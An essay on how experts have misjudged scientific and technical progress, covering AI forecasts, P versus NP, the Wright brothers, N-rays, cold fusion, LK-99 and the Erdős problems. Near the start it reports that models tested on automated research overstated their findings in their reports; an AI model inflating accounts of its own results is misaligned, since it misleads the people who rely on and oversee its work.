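Some recorded forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, predicted the scores AI agents would reach on programming tasks by the middle of that year. In late September the best agents were still a few points short. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, a July 2021 analysis of 64 questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The first MATH forecasts, made a month later, badly underestimated progress.

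Forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate. Around the end of 2024, a survey asked people to predict benchmark scores a year ahead, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The errors were smaller than in 2022, partly because forecasters by then had several years of results to extend, whereas the people who predicted MATH scores in 2021 had almost none.

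Doubts about automated research have also held up better than doubts about mathematics. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test in which models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and the models overstated their findings in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

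Kirgis and colleagues had tried something similar in July. They gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers.

These tests were small and don't support a forecast about next year's models, but they are consistent with part of LeCun's explanation. A program can check a proof in Lean and immediately give the model feedback on whether each step is valid. Nothing comparable exists for judging whether an experiment was worth running or whether its result supports the conclusions drawn from it, so models get much less practice at these judgments.

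### P versus NP

In response to the proof of VP ≠ VNP, two leading complexity theorists made opposite forecasts about a more famous problem, P versus NP. This is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A finished Sudoku, for example, takes moments to check but may take hours to solve. Trying every possibility would take far too long, since a puzzle with only 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ combinations. Most experts believe that no fast general method exists, which would mean P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved this by 3 December 2026.

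After AI produced a run of results in his field, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog on 25 November that he felt for the first time "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Lance Fortnow had called VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year in computational complexity, but in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, published in December 2026, he repeated an old prediction about P ≠ NP: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

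Fortnow's claim that there is no good approach to the problem is about the methods available now, but he bases a much longer forecast on it. His view has technical grounds. VP ≠ VNP concerns only calculations by addition and multiplication, while P versus NP covers anything a computer can do. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a large family of proof methods can't settle the question if certain kinds of encryption are secure. A proof would have to avoid those methods and overcome other known obstacles.

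Aaronson knows these obstacles well, having helped to discover one of them. He is betting that AI will find a way around them because it has just solved several problems that seemed out of reach. Fortnow can point out that those were different problems. A proof next year would refute Fortnow. Aaronson gave no date, so it is less clear how long a wait without a proof would refute him, but he can hardly have meant decades.

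## Announced breakthroughs that experts rejected, 1903 to 2025

Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about a proof that nobody has announced, but when somebody announces a breakthrough, experts can ask for the evidence. Röntgen ended Kelvin's doubts about X-rays within weeks by sending him the paper. The Wright brothers could have ended the doubts about flight almost as quickly, but they stopped flying for more than two years after their best early flights.

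### Flights that few people saw

Chanute (1904) accepted the Wrights' claim within two weeks of the first flights. He had visited their camp in November 1903 and knew how well they could glide, so he had little reason to doubt that they had added an engine. People who hadn't seen the gliders found the story much harder to believe.

In 1904 and 1905 the Wright brothers practised over a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton, Ohio. Kelly recounts in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* that they invited the local newspapers to their first trial there. At least a dozen reporters came, but the engine misfired, the wind was weak and the machine went only about sixty feet. One or two reporters came back the next day, saw nothing better, and never returned. Passengers on a nearby tram line saw later flights and called at the Dayton Daily News to ask why it had printed nothing, and the city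 editor told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it."

By the autumn of 1905 the Wrights had a practical aeroplane. In a letter of 19 October, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1905), Wilbur listed six flights in ten days, the longest covering 24 miles in 38 minutes. Friends who had watched "could not keep silent", the Daily News ran a story on the evening of the longest flight, and the brothers stopped flying. In his reply, *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (Chanute, 1905), Chanute called it "a perfect marvel" that they had stayed out of the newspapers so long.

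Kelly, the Wrights' authorised biographer, thought journalists had invented the brothers' secrecy to excuse their own failure. That is fair for 1904, when the brothers invited the press. But Wilbur wrote in the October letter that they had never intended to show the machine before agreeing on a sale. They had no patent yet and feared rivals would copy them. According to Air & Space's *1908*, they did not fly for the next two and a half years while they looked for buyers.

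The US War Department told the Wright brothers that it would do nothing until somebody produced a machine that could fly level and carry an operator. The Wrights wanted a contract before showing officials a flight, but their terms would have protected a skeptical buyer. They told the British War Office that it would not have to accept the machine unless it flew at least fifty miles in a trial.

### Scientific American changes its mind

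In January 1906 the editors of Scientific American read the Wrights' figures in a French motoring paper and published *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* (Scientific American, 1906). They pointed out that Langley had never successfully launched his full-sized machine. They asked why the brothers would offer their invention to France before their own country, and why they would not fly in public. Above all, they couldn't believe that American reporters, who would come "down the chimney" for a story, had missed months of flights near a large town. *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (Van Hare, 2016) reprints much of the article.

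The editors were right that silence can be evidence, but only if people would probably have spoken up had the claim been true. Dayton's newspapermen had stayed quiet mainly because they thought flight was impossible, a belief Kelly attributes partly to articles by scientists such as Newcomb. The editors treated their silence as independent evidence. Amos Root, who published a beekeeping magazine, had offered Scientific American better evidence, his account of watching the Wrights fly a full circle in September 1904, but the editor didn't use it.

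Scientific American corrected itself in twelve weeks. The Wrights had sent the Aero Club of America the names of seventeen witnesses, and the magazine's editors sent them all a list of questions. Eleven replied, and in April the magazine's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) presented the flights as fact. According to the introduction to Wright and Wright's *In Their Own Words*, the engineer William Hammer had also gone to Dayton and told the Aero Club that the claims were true.

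### The French doubters

The Aéro-Club de France had similar evidence even earlier. In December 1905 one of its American members, Frank Lahm, asked his brother-in-law in Ohio, Henry Weaver, to investigate the Wrights. Weaver had never heard of them. Orville Wright took him to meet witnesses. A four-year-old boy ran around the room imitating the propeller, and a neighbouring farmer said he had watched the machine circle until he thought it would never stop. Weaver left Dayton convinced that the brothers had flown.

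When Lahm read Weaver's report to the club, the members argued late into the night, and nearly all remained skeptical. Kelly adds that many did not want to believe it, because several Frenchmen hoped to be the first to fly. *The Prize Patrol* recounts that in February 1906 the Paris edition of the New York Herald wrote that the Wrights were "either fliers or liars".

Ernest Archdeacon, a wealthy promoter of French aviation, grew more doubtful of the Wrights over time. In a November 1907 speech, translated in a footnote to *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (Chanute, 1908), he spoke of their "phantom machine" and said that France had made the first authentic powered flights. He complained that the brothers had not flown before official observers and a crowd. That justified withholding a prize or a record, but not ignoring the people who had seen them fly.

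Wilbur was just as dismissive of the French. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1908), dated 1 January 1908, he repeated an earlier prediction that other inventors would need at least five years to reach "an independent solution" of the problem of flight. He noted that Archdeacon, the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont and the French army captain Ferdinand Ferber had predicted two years earlier that somebody in France would surpass the Wrights within three months.

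Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris in 1 minute 28 seconds and won a prize of 50,000 francs. Scientific American's *The Farman Aeroplane wins the Deutsch-Archdeacon Prize* (1908) points out that although Farman's engine had three times the power of the Wrights', his machine could barely lift an extra 33 pounds, so it couldn't carry fuel for a long flight. Nor had he shown that it could fly safely in a strong wind. The editors had by now become more credulous, and credited two Americans besides the Wrights, Augustus Herring and Gustave Whitehead, with successful powered machines, though most historians reject Whitehead's claim.

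Whether Farman refuted Wilbur's forecast depends on three of its words:

- **"Solution"**: Farman flew a circuit, but the Wrights had done that in 1904 and had since flown for 38 minutes. French pilots didn't match that time until the autumn of 1908.
- **"Independent"**: French designers had started from copies of the Wrights' 1902 glider, as Dayton History Books recounts, and from August 1908 they could watch Wilbur fly.
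- **"Years"**: Wilbur didn't say when the five years began.

By August 1909 a Frenchman had beaten Wilbur's 1908 record of an hour and a half, so the forecast was too pessimistic about how soon others would fly well, though Wilbur could have replied that they had learned from him. In another letter to Chanute, on 16 January 1908, he admitted that he would have liked to win the prize "for sentimental reasons" (Wright, 1908).

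The French experimenters' failures hurt the Wrights more than French successes did. Wilbur told Chanute on 27 January that the main difficulty was convincing army officials that any aeroplane could be practical, and that each French setback made the officials more doubtful (Wright, 1908).

On 8 August 1908 Wilbur flew in public at a racecourse near Le Mans. Beforehand, Archdeacon sat in the grandstand explaining what was wrong with the machine's design, according to Dayton History Books' *When Wilbur Wright Won France*. Wilbur stayed up for only 1 minute 45 seconds, hardly longer than Farman had, but he banked into his turns and steered wherever he liked. The French pilots watching knew their own machines couldn't do this. Another skeptic from the club, the balloonist Edouard Surcouf, called the disbelief the greatest error of the century.

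Many histories wrongly report that Archdeacon then apologised for a "flagrant injustice". Wright Brothers History's *Ernest Archdeacon Didn't Say That* (2026) traces the words to the journalist François Peyrey and lists five biographies that repeat the mistake. Archdeacon told the New York Herald that French machines were superior because they had wheels and could take off without a rail. He no longer doubted that the Wrights could fly and was now defending French designs.

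### N-rays

In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after his university at Nancy. He said it made a small electric spark, or a faintly glowing screen, look slightly brighter, and dozens of French scientists reported seeing the effect. The claim was easy to believe because X-rays had been discovered only eight years earlier. Unlike the Wrights, Blondlot was also eminent, published his results promptly and let visitors into his laboratory.

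Several leading physicists elsewhere, including Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany, tried to reproduce the effect and saw nothing. Blondlot's supporters replied that observers needed practice and sensitive eyes. This was possible, so the failed attempts couldn't settle the matter.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy in September 1904. Blondlot showed him an aluminium prism that he said spread N-rays into a spectrum, as a glass prism does with light. In a dark room, an observer moved a thin glowing strip across the spectrum and read off the positions where it brightened. Wood secretly removed the prism, but the observer still reported bright spots in the same places. Without a prism there could be no spectrum, so the readings must have come from the observer's expectations.

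Wood used Blondlot's equipment and a trained observer from Blondlot's laboratory, so he did not have to assume anything about what N-rays were or how skilled an observer must be. He published the result in Nature the same month, and interest outside France soon collapsed, though Blondlot never accepted the result. If Blondlot had kept visitors out, as the Wrights did, belief in N-rays might have lasted much longer.

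The polywater claim lasted about a decade. In the 1960s, Soviet chemists led by Boris Deryagin reported that water condensed in very thin quartz tubes became thick and dense, with a much lower freezing point. Some Western scientists thought they had confirmed a new form of water. The samples were so tiny that few people could analyse them properly, but around 1970 Denis Rousseau at Bell Labs found that they were full of impurities. He also showed that their infrared spectrum closely resembled that of his own sweat. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that he had been wrong.

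### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water to pack its deuterium, a form of hydrogen with one neutron in its nucleus, into a palladium rod. They reported that the cell gave off more heat than the electricity could explain, in some cases more than ten watts per cubic centimetre of palladium, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing.

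Physicists could test this conclusion with arithmetic. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they almost always do so in one of two ways, which are about equally common:

| Products | Energy released | Neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 and a neutron | 3.27 MeV | 1 |
| Tritium and a proton | 4.03 MeV | 0 |

One MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, and one watt is one joule per second. The number of neutrons for each watt follows:

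- Average energy per fusion: (3.27 + 4.03) ÷ 2 = 3.65 MeV, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules
- Fusions needed for one watt: 1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² per second
- Neutrons, from half of those fusions: about 0.9 × 10¹², or roughly a trillion per second

Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 neutrons per second from their cold fusion cell. Fusion that produced even one watt would release 20 million times as many, probably enough to give a fatal dose of radiation to a person who worked beside the cell all day. Physicists soon found faults in the neutron measurement too.

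Fleischmann and Pons replied that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process. Some supporters suggested that the nuclei were forming helium-4, a reaction that emits no neutrons. But in known physics this happens only about once in several million fusions, and each time it releases a powerful gamma ray, which nobody had detected. The nuclei would therefore have had to overcome their electrical repulsion at room temperature, form helium-4 almost every time, and release their energy without the gamma ray. None of this is logically impossible, but the heat was almost the only evidence for it.

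On 1 May, a Caltech team told the American Physical Society that it had found no excess heat, neutrons or tritium. Heat is easy to mismeasure, and team member Nathan Lewis argued that poor mixing in the Utah cells could make one part warmer than another, so a single thermometer could give a misleading reading. Britain's Harwell laboratory, which Fleischmann had advised, gave up in June. Georgia Tech had announced in April that it had detected neutrons, but withdrew the claim within days because its detector was responding to heat.

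A few laboratories did report excess heat, and supporters said the others had not packed enough deuterium into the metal. That objection has some merit, because a failed replication proves little if the experimenters left out an essential step. McGrath and Solter, for example, failed to clone mice in 1984 partly because their procedure was wrong. But the objection didn't apply to a test by Michael Salamon, a physicist at the University of Utah, who placed detectors beside Pons's own cells for several weeks and found no sign of fusion.

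In November 1989 a US Energy Department panel concluded that the cold fusion experiments gave no convincing evidence of a useful energy source or a new nuclear process. It opposed a special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments. In 2004 the department asked eighteen reviewers to reassess the evidence. They divided about evenly on whether the excess heat was real, but most were not convinced that nuclear reactions had caused it, and the department's conclusion hardly changed.

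Google then paid for a search by about thirty researchers, who reported in Nature in 2019 that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. In 2025 a related group in Canada fired deuterium nuclei into palladium and counted neutrons to measure the fusion rate. Using an electric current to pack in more deuterium raised the rate by about 15 percent, but the output was around a billionth of a watt, far less than the apparatus consumed. Fleischmann and Pons were right that palladium can hold deuterium in a way that slightly helps fusion, but the rejection of their main claim has held for 37 years.

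### LK-99

In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Superconductors carry current with no resistance and expel magnetic fields. All known superconductors needed extreme cold or enormous pressure, and a cheap material that needed neither would transform electrical engineering. The team showed that LK-99's resistance dropped sharply at about 105°C and released a video of a flake partly floating above a magnet.

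Many physicists doubted LK-99 because earlier claims of room-temperature superconductivity had failed. Those failures made it unlikely to work, but no known law forbids a room-temperature superconductor, so the doubters had to explain the measurements. The chemist Prashant Jain recognised the temperature at which LK-99's resistance dropped. Copper sulfide, an impurity that the Korean recipe leaves behind, changes its structure at about 104°C, and its resistance falls steeply as it cools past that point. A group in Beijing measured copper sulfide directly and found a similar drop. Other researchers made flakes that half floated because they were weakly magnetic.

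Within four weeks of the announcement, a Max Planck laboratory in Stuttgart had grown crystals of LK-99 without the sulfide. The crystals were transparent and purple and had a resistance of millions of ohms, so the pure material is an insulator.

The Korean team had published its recipe for LK-99, and other laboratories could follow it with ordinary equipment. This is the main reason the LK-99 claim took weeks to settle, while the Wrights' claim took years. Plausibility was a poor guide, since the nonexistent N-rays seemed believable and the Wrights' real flight of 24 miles did not. The doubters who turned out to be right had checked for something that had to be true if the claim was true, such as a changed spectrum or a flood of neutrons. Archdeacon's only evidence was the lack of a demonstration, which justified waiting but not calling the Wrights' machine a phantom.

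### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions, which anyone could check by reading them. Weil deleted the post. The search was still useful, because some of the papers were obscure and Bloom had missed them.

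Less than three months later, in January 2026, GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic solved Erdős problem 728, with a proof in Lean. The problem concerns when one product of factorials divides another. (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) Terence Tao judged that AI had solved it more or less on its own, though the proof resembled earlier work. AI solved several more Erdős problems that month. Mathematicians searched the literature each time and sometimes found that an older paper already contained all or most of the answer. AI proved much more famous conjectures that autumn.

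Bloom was right to reject the announcement, and the later solutions don't change that, because he judged only that one claim and did not predict what AI would do next. Some readers took his correction as a sign that language models could not do original mathematics. They made the same mistake as people who watched Langley's machine fall into the river and concluded that nobody would fly soon.

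## Why specialists and pioneers misjudged how close they were

The physicists who rejected cold fusion could check someone's measurements, but Newcomb, Rutherford and Coulom were judging work that nobody had done yet, so their mistakes need a different explanation. The best-known explanation comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who in 1962 divided failed predictions into two kinds.

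### Clarke's two failures

Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints much of the chapter. In what Clarke called a failure of nerve, an expert has all the necessary facts but won't accept where they lead. He put Newcomb in this group. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for vital ones that are still undiscovered. Clarke thought this kind of failure more forgivable.

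One of Clarke's examples was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never know the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies. About 25 years later, scientists learned to read it from starlight with a spectroscope. Clarke thought nobody could have imagined that instrument, but this is a little too generous to Comte. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight in 1814, though nobody yet knew that chemical elements caused them.

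Clarke's other example, Rutherford, fits less well. Rutherford said in 1933 that a single nuclear reaction could release more energy than it takes to start, a possibility Clarke thought he had overlooked. He was also right to reject Szilard's first idea for a chain reaction, which was unworkable. He was missing a fact about uranium that nobody knew yet. Reports of his speech differ on whether he allowed for such unknown facts, since "the means at present at our disposal" allows for them and "not likely ever" hardly does.

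Newcomb had the facts he needed, as Clarke said, but a lack of courage doesn't seem to explain his mistake, and nobody can check whether he was afraid of the right answer. Anyone can check his algebra, which held the speed fixed when he enlarged his imaginary machine. He also seems not to have followed how light engines had become.

Computer Go in 2014 and protein structure in 2018 don't clearly belong to either kind. Neural networks, reinforcement learning and tree search were all well known, so no fact of nature was missing, but nobody had shown how well they would work together. AlQuraishi had even built some of the parts. He had his own end-to-end program, and his group had spent two years on networks that work directly on a protein's atoms in three dimensions before DeepMind used the same general approach. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he wrote that it was "a bit painful to get scooped".

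### Problems with no known path

AlQuraishi's explanation of his mistake covers more of the cases than Clarke's explanation does. In an engineering problem, he wrote, competent people know which pieces are needed, and success depends on whether they have the resources. In a scientific problem, nobody knows the whole route to the answer, which may turn out to be easy but could take a year, a decade or a century to find. He thought protein structure prediction had been a scientific problem until 2020, so he could not estimate when it would be solved, despite knowing the subject well.

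AlQuraishi expected that some of the remaining engineering problems, such as handling proteins with artificial amino acids, might take more hours of work than the central problem had.

If he is right, experts should make smaller errors about engineering problems. The cases mostly fit this. The COVID-19 vaccine was largely an engineering problem by June 2020, and it took between half and two thirds of the time specialists expected. Bohr was roughly right about how much effort a uranium bomb would take, and Woolley about the price of a Moon landing. In contrast, Coulom guessed that Go would take ten years and it took two, while Wilbur Wright said flight would take fifty years and it also took about two.

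As expected, experts are also sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic about scientific problems. Simon and Newell expected a computer chess champion in ten years, but it took forty. They believed they already had the beginnings of the necessary theory, so they treated a scientific problem as mostly an engineering one.

That mistake points to a weakness in the distinction, because people may not know which kind of problem they have until they solve it. But in December 2020 AlQuraishi also applied it to problems that were still open. He classed predicting protein complexes as engineering and the process of folding as science, and wasn't sure about predicting the several shapes that one protein can take. In line with that classification, progress since then has been fast on complexes, slower on multiple shapes, and slowest on the folding process. He also doubted that DeepMind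 would make a comparable advance on the folding process within five years, and he seems to have been right.

### Forecasting the old method

An expert can be right about the known methods and still miss a breakthrough that comes from a new one. The best way to test this explanation is to check how well the known methods were working when the new one arrived.

The protein contest allows such a comparison, because about a hundred other groups entered in 2020, and AlQuraishi had forecast their progress fairly well. In 2018, he expected that by 2022 the typical model would have an error of about 4 ångströms along the protein's backbone. Judging by the second-best group in 2020, he thought that would have been about right. But AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms, and it produced the best model for 88 of the 97 targets. On some targets, it scored almost 90, while the next best method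 scored about 20, no better than a random guess.

Rutherford's dismissal also holds up under the same test, since firing protons at lithium never became a source of power. Coulom's estimate of ten years holds up less well, because the earlier trend in Go already pointed to a much sooner date, 2018 or 2019.

The explanation fails for Newcomb, because the Wrights flew without the new metal or new force he had said flight would require. They contributed a new way of controlling the machine and better measurements of wings, but his argument was about weight and lift, and he misjudged both for existing materials and engines.

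### Do outsiders see further?

Clarke blamed some failures on expertise itself, writing that "Too great a burden of knowledge can clog the wheels of imagination". If so, outsiders may have an advantage. An outsider here is a person or group without standing in the field whose members consider the problem theirs.

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) looked for this advantage in contests run by InnoCentive, a company that posts research problems online with cash prizes. It covered 166 problems from 26 firms, whose own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of them. At least one problem was downloaded by 14,659 people, and 993 submitted answers. The firms judged the answers without knowing who had sent them and declared 49 of the problems solved.

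The researchers then surveyed everyone who had submitted an answer and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Each person rated the problem from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). After allowing for hours worked and other differences, each point further from the solver's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent, so the odds were only about a fifth higher at 7 than at 1. The estimate was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out entries by teams.

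Women were also more likely to win, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's exclusion from the scientific establishment. But women who read a problem were less likely than men to submit an answer, so the women who submitted one may have been more confident in it.

The winners were hardly amateurs. Nearly two thirds of the people surveyed had doctorates, and 72.5 percent of the winners had built at least partly on solutions they or others had already developed. Solvers with fewer scientific interests did slightly better, which suggests that specializing in another field helped. The firms had also posted problems their own specialists couldn't solve. If insiders solve nine problems out of ten and post the tenth, a study of the tenth will make outsiders look better than they are in general.

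The paper's historical example has a similar complication. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, its chief scientific adviser on the matter, held that only astronomy could solve the problem, but the carpenter and clockmaker John Harrison succeeded with a very accurate clock. Harrison was an outsider to astronomy but an expert on clocks. Newton was wrong to rule out clocks but right that astronomy could work, since a method based on the Moon's position also became practical in the 1760s.

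The Wrights, Szilard and DeepMind were outsiders in a similarly limited way:

- **The Wrights** had no degrees and made bicycles for a living. But hardly anyone had a profession in flight to be outside of, and by the summer of 1901 Chanute was telling them that nobody had glided better.
- **Szilard** was a trained physicist who had never worked on nuclei. This may have helped him to think of the neutron chain reaction, but he then spent years on the wrong elements. Hahn, who had over thirty years' experience of radioactive substances, made the discovery that Szilard needed.
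- **DeepMind** was new to proteins in 2016, but AlQuraishi wrote that predicting their structure had become almost entirely a machine-learning problem by the end of the decade. In Go it wasn't an outsider at all. David Silver had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go, and Aja Huang had written one of the strongest Go programs.

AlQuraishi credited DeepMind's win mostly to the particular people on the team and then to how they worked, not to a fresh view of proteins. They were experienced professionals with few administrative duties and one shared goal, and eighteen of them were joint first authors. University laboratories, by contrast, keep losing their trained students, whose careers depend on individual credit.

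### Eminent scientists and the people they deter

Outsiders may also be scarce because eminent specialists discourage them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified the 452 of nearly 13,000 leading researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They then compared the small fields in which each had recently published with similar fields whose leading researchers had lived.

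After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the field before, and an unusually large share of these papers became highly cited.

The stars do not seem to have deliberately blocked outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award US government health research grants, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous scientist. They also found that the newcomers' total output did not increase, because the newcomers had moved over from other subjects. The new papers brought fresh ideas but mostly did not overturn the field's accepted views.

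The philosophical paper *The Constraining Influence of the Revolutionary* makes the stronger claim that a scientist who has made one revolutionary advance often holds up the next until retirement or death. Rutherford died in October 1937, fourteen months before Hahn and Strassmann found barium, but his doubts evidently hadn't deterred Fermi's group or the Berlin chemists, who had both been bombarding uranium since 1934. He had even encouraged the search for the neutron, which his own laboratory found. Newcomb had no comparable standing in aeronautics. Of the doubters in these cases, Vannevar Bush is the most likely to have delayed something, through his influence over military budgets.

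### What the doubters could have known

Some experts may have been wrong because the people ahead of them kept quiet. That depends on when the decisive information became public:

| Judgement | Information that would have changed it | When it was public |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, October 1903 | Engine weights, and how lift depends on speed | By 1901 |
| Rutherford, September 1933 | Neutrons split uranium, which releases more neutrons | January to March 1939 |
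| Coulom, spring 2014 | Neural networks can predict about half of an expert's moves | December 2014 |
| AlQuraishi, December 2018 | How AlphaFold 2 works | December 2020 in outline, July 2021 in full |

Secrecy explains almost none of these errors. Newcomb could have looked up what he needed, because the Wrights became secretive only in 1905 and Wilbur had lectured to engineers about his gliders in 1901. Rutherford could not have learned about fission from anyone, since nobody had discovered it. Szilard's secret patent would not have helped later doubters much, because it named no element that he had shown would work.

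DeepMind kept its work secret between contests, which can explain why AlQuraishi and others didn't revise their forecasts in 2019 and 2020. But AlQuraishi made his original forecast before AlphaFold 2 existed, so secrecy doesn't explain why it was wrong. Even after he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he moved his guess only part of the way to the actual score.

Secrecy probably matters more for the mathematics of 2026. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from an unreleased model, so outside forecasters could not test it beforehand.

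### Resistance to new ideas

Another explanation is that scientists resist new ideas. The sociologist Bernard Barber pointed out in *Science* in 1961 that this resistance conflicts with the value scientists place on open-mindedness. In *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) collected examples from Nobel laureates' autobiographies, lectures and interviews. He found 19 laureates whose discoveries had met scepticism and 24 whose prizewinning work had run into trouble with journal editors or referees.

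Some of these were real dismissals. One referee wrote that a sample of very cold helium "cannot do what the authors are suggesting it does", and the authors won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Physics for showing that it did. People often told Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer that their microscope, which can show single atoms, should not, in principle, have worked.

Many of the other rejections had little to do with whether the work was correct. In 1937 Nature turned away Hans Krebs's first report on how cells get energy from food because it already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks. It offered to hold the report until it had room, but Krebs sent it to another journal, which published it within two months. Referees objected to Murray Gell-Mann's name for some new particles. A journal twice rejected Richard Ernst's paper on magnetic resonance as not original enough, and Ernst later admitted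 that he hadn't foreseen how important it would be either.

Campanario looked only for cases of resistance, and he relied on Nobel winners' own accounts. More than 500 people had won a science Nobel by then, so his examples cover a small minority, though he can't have found every case. His sample also leaves out all the papers that deserved to be rejected. Referees turned down Baruch Blumberg's paper on the cause of hepatitis partly because so many people had already proposed a virus. Blumberg was right, but most of the earlier proposals must have been wrong, so the referees had good reason to doubt his.

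Resistance is also a poor explanation for the best-known mistaken dismissals, because most of the specialists accepted the result quickly once they saw it. Oppenheimer accepted fission within minutes of seeing the evidence. AlphaFold 2 made parts of many researchers' work obsolete, but AlQuraishi thought these researchers agreed about its importance more than any other group did. He found more mixed reactions on Twitter among scientists further from the subject. If stubborn resistance were the cause, the researchers whose work was affected would have been the more reluctant group.

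### Why pioneers doubted themselves

None of this explains the people who were closest to success. Wilbur Wright was hardly defending an old theory against himself. His case is often told together with those of Fermi and Coulom, and AlQuraishi can join them because he had built an early version of one part of AlphaFold 2. They were in quite different situations when they spoke:

| Person | What had just happened | What remained unsolved | Audience | When it was recorded |
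|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, August 1901 | A disappointing glider | Lift, turning, engine | His brother | 1908 or later |
| Fermi, early 1939 | The discovery of fission | Whether it frees enough neutrons | Two colleagues | About 20 years later |
| Coulom, spring 2014 | A win with a four-stone start | Winning without the stones | A journalist | At the time |
| AlQuraishi, December 2018 | The best contest in years | Exact positions of atoms | Readers of his blog | Partly then, partly in 2020 |

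Some of them may have been discouraged by a recent failure. This fits Wilbur Wright well, who had cheered up within a month and was telling engineers that two of the three main difficulties were partly solved. It also fits Szilard, who gave up his patent after his experiments with indium failed. But it doesn't fit Fermi, Coulom and AlQuraishi, who had all just seen good news.

Pioneers may also misjudge how close they are because they know too much about what remains to be done. Suppose five parts of a problem are unsolved and each looks like two years' work. Someone who expects to solve them one after another will predict ten years. If a single discovery then settles four of them, the whole job may take only four years. Something like this happened with proteins. AlQuraishi expected programs to get the overall fold right by about 2022 and the fine details by the late 2020s, but AlphaFold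 2 did both at once. Similarly, the Wrights used measurements from their wind tunnel to design both their wings and their propellers.

This is probably the best of the explanations, but it doesn't mean that close knowledge makes people more pessimistic than everybody else. People further from the work were usually even more pessimistic than the pioneers and specialists. Hut, an astrophysicist, thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, while the Go programmers Coulom and Yamashita said ten and four. Chanute was far more hopeful about flight than Newcomb. In 2022, specialists gave higher odds than superforecasters to the AI results that later occurred.

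Professional caution explains some of the rest. A scientist looks more foolish for promising a breakthrough that doesn't come than for failing to predict one that does. Coulom told the journalist he didn't like making predictions, and AlQuraishi was trying to calm people who had left the 2018 meeting excited. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the chain reaction. Professional caution can't explain Wilbur's remark, because he made it privately to Orville.

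A more basic objection is that some of these remarks may not have been forecasts at all. Wilbur's survives only in later recollections, which disagree about how long he expected the wait to be. He was tired and complaining on the way home, rather than estimating a date. Had he firmly believed that flight was fifty years away, he would have had little reason to spend that autumn measuring wings. Similarly, Fermi was already preparing to look for neutrons when he called a chain reaction a remote possibility.

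A person's actions are therefore often better evidence than someone else's memory of their words. By that standard, Szilard's loss of hope is the most convincing example. He described it at the time in a letter to the Admiralty, and he was giving up a patent he had spent more than four years trying to make useful.

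## How typical such cases are

Discouragement, caution and overestimates of the remaining work may explain why a dismissal was wrong, but not how often dismissals are wrong. Estimating that would also require counting the dismissals that turned out to be right, which hardly anyone records.

### Books of blunders

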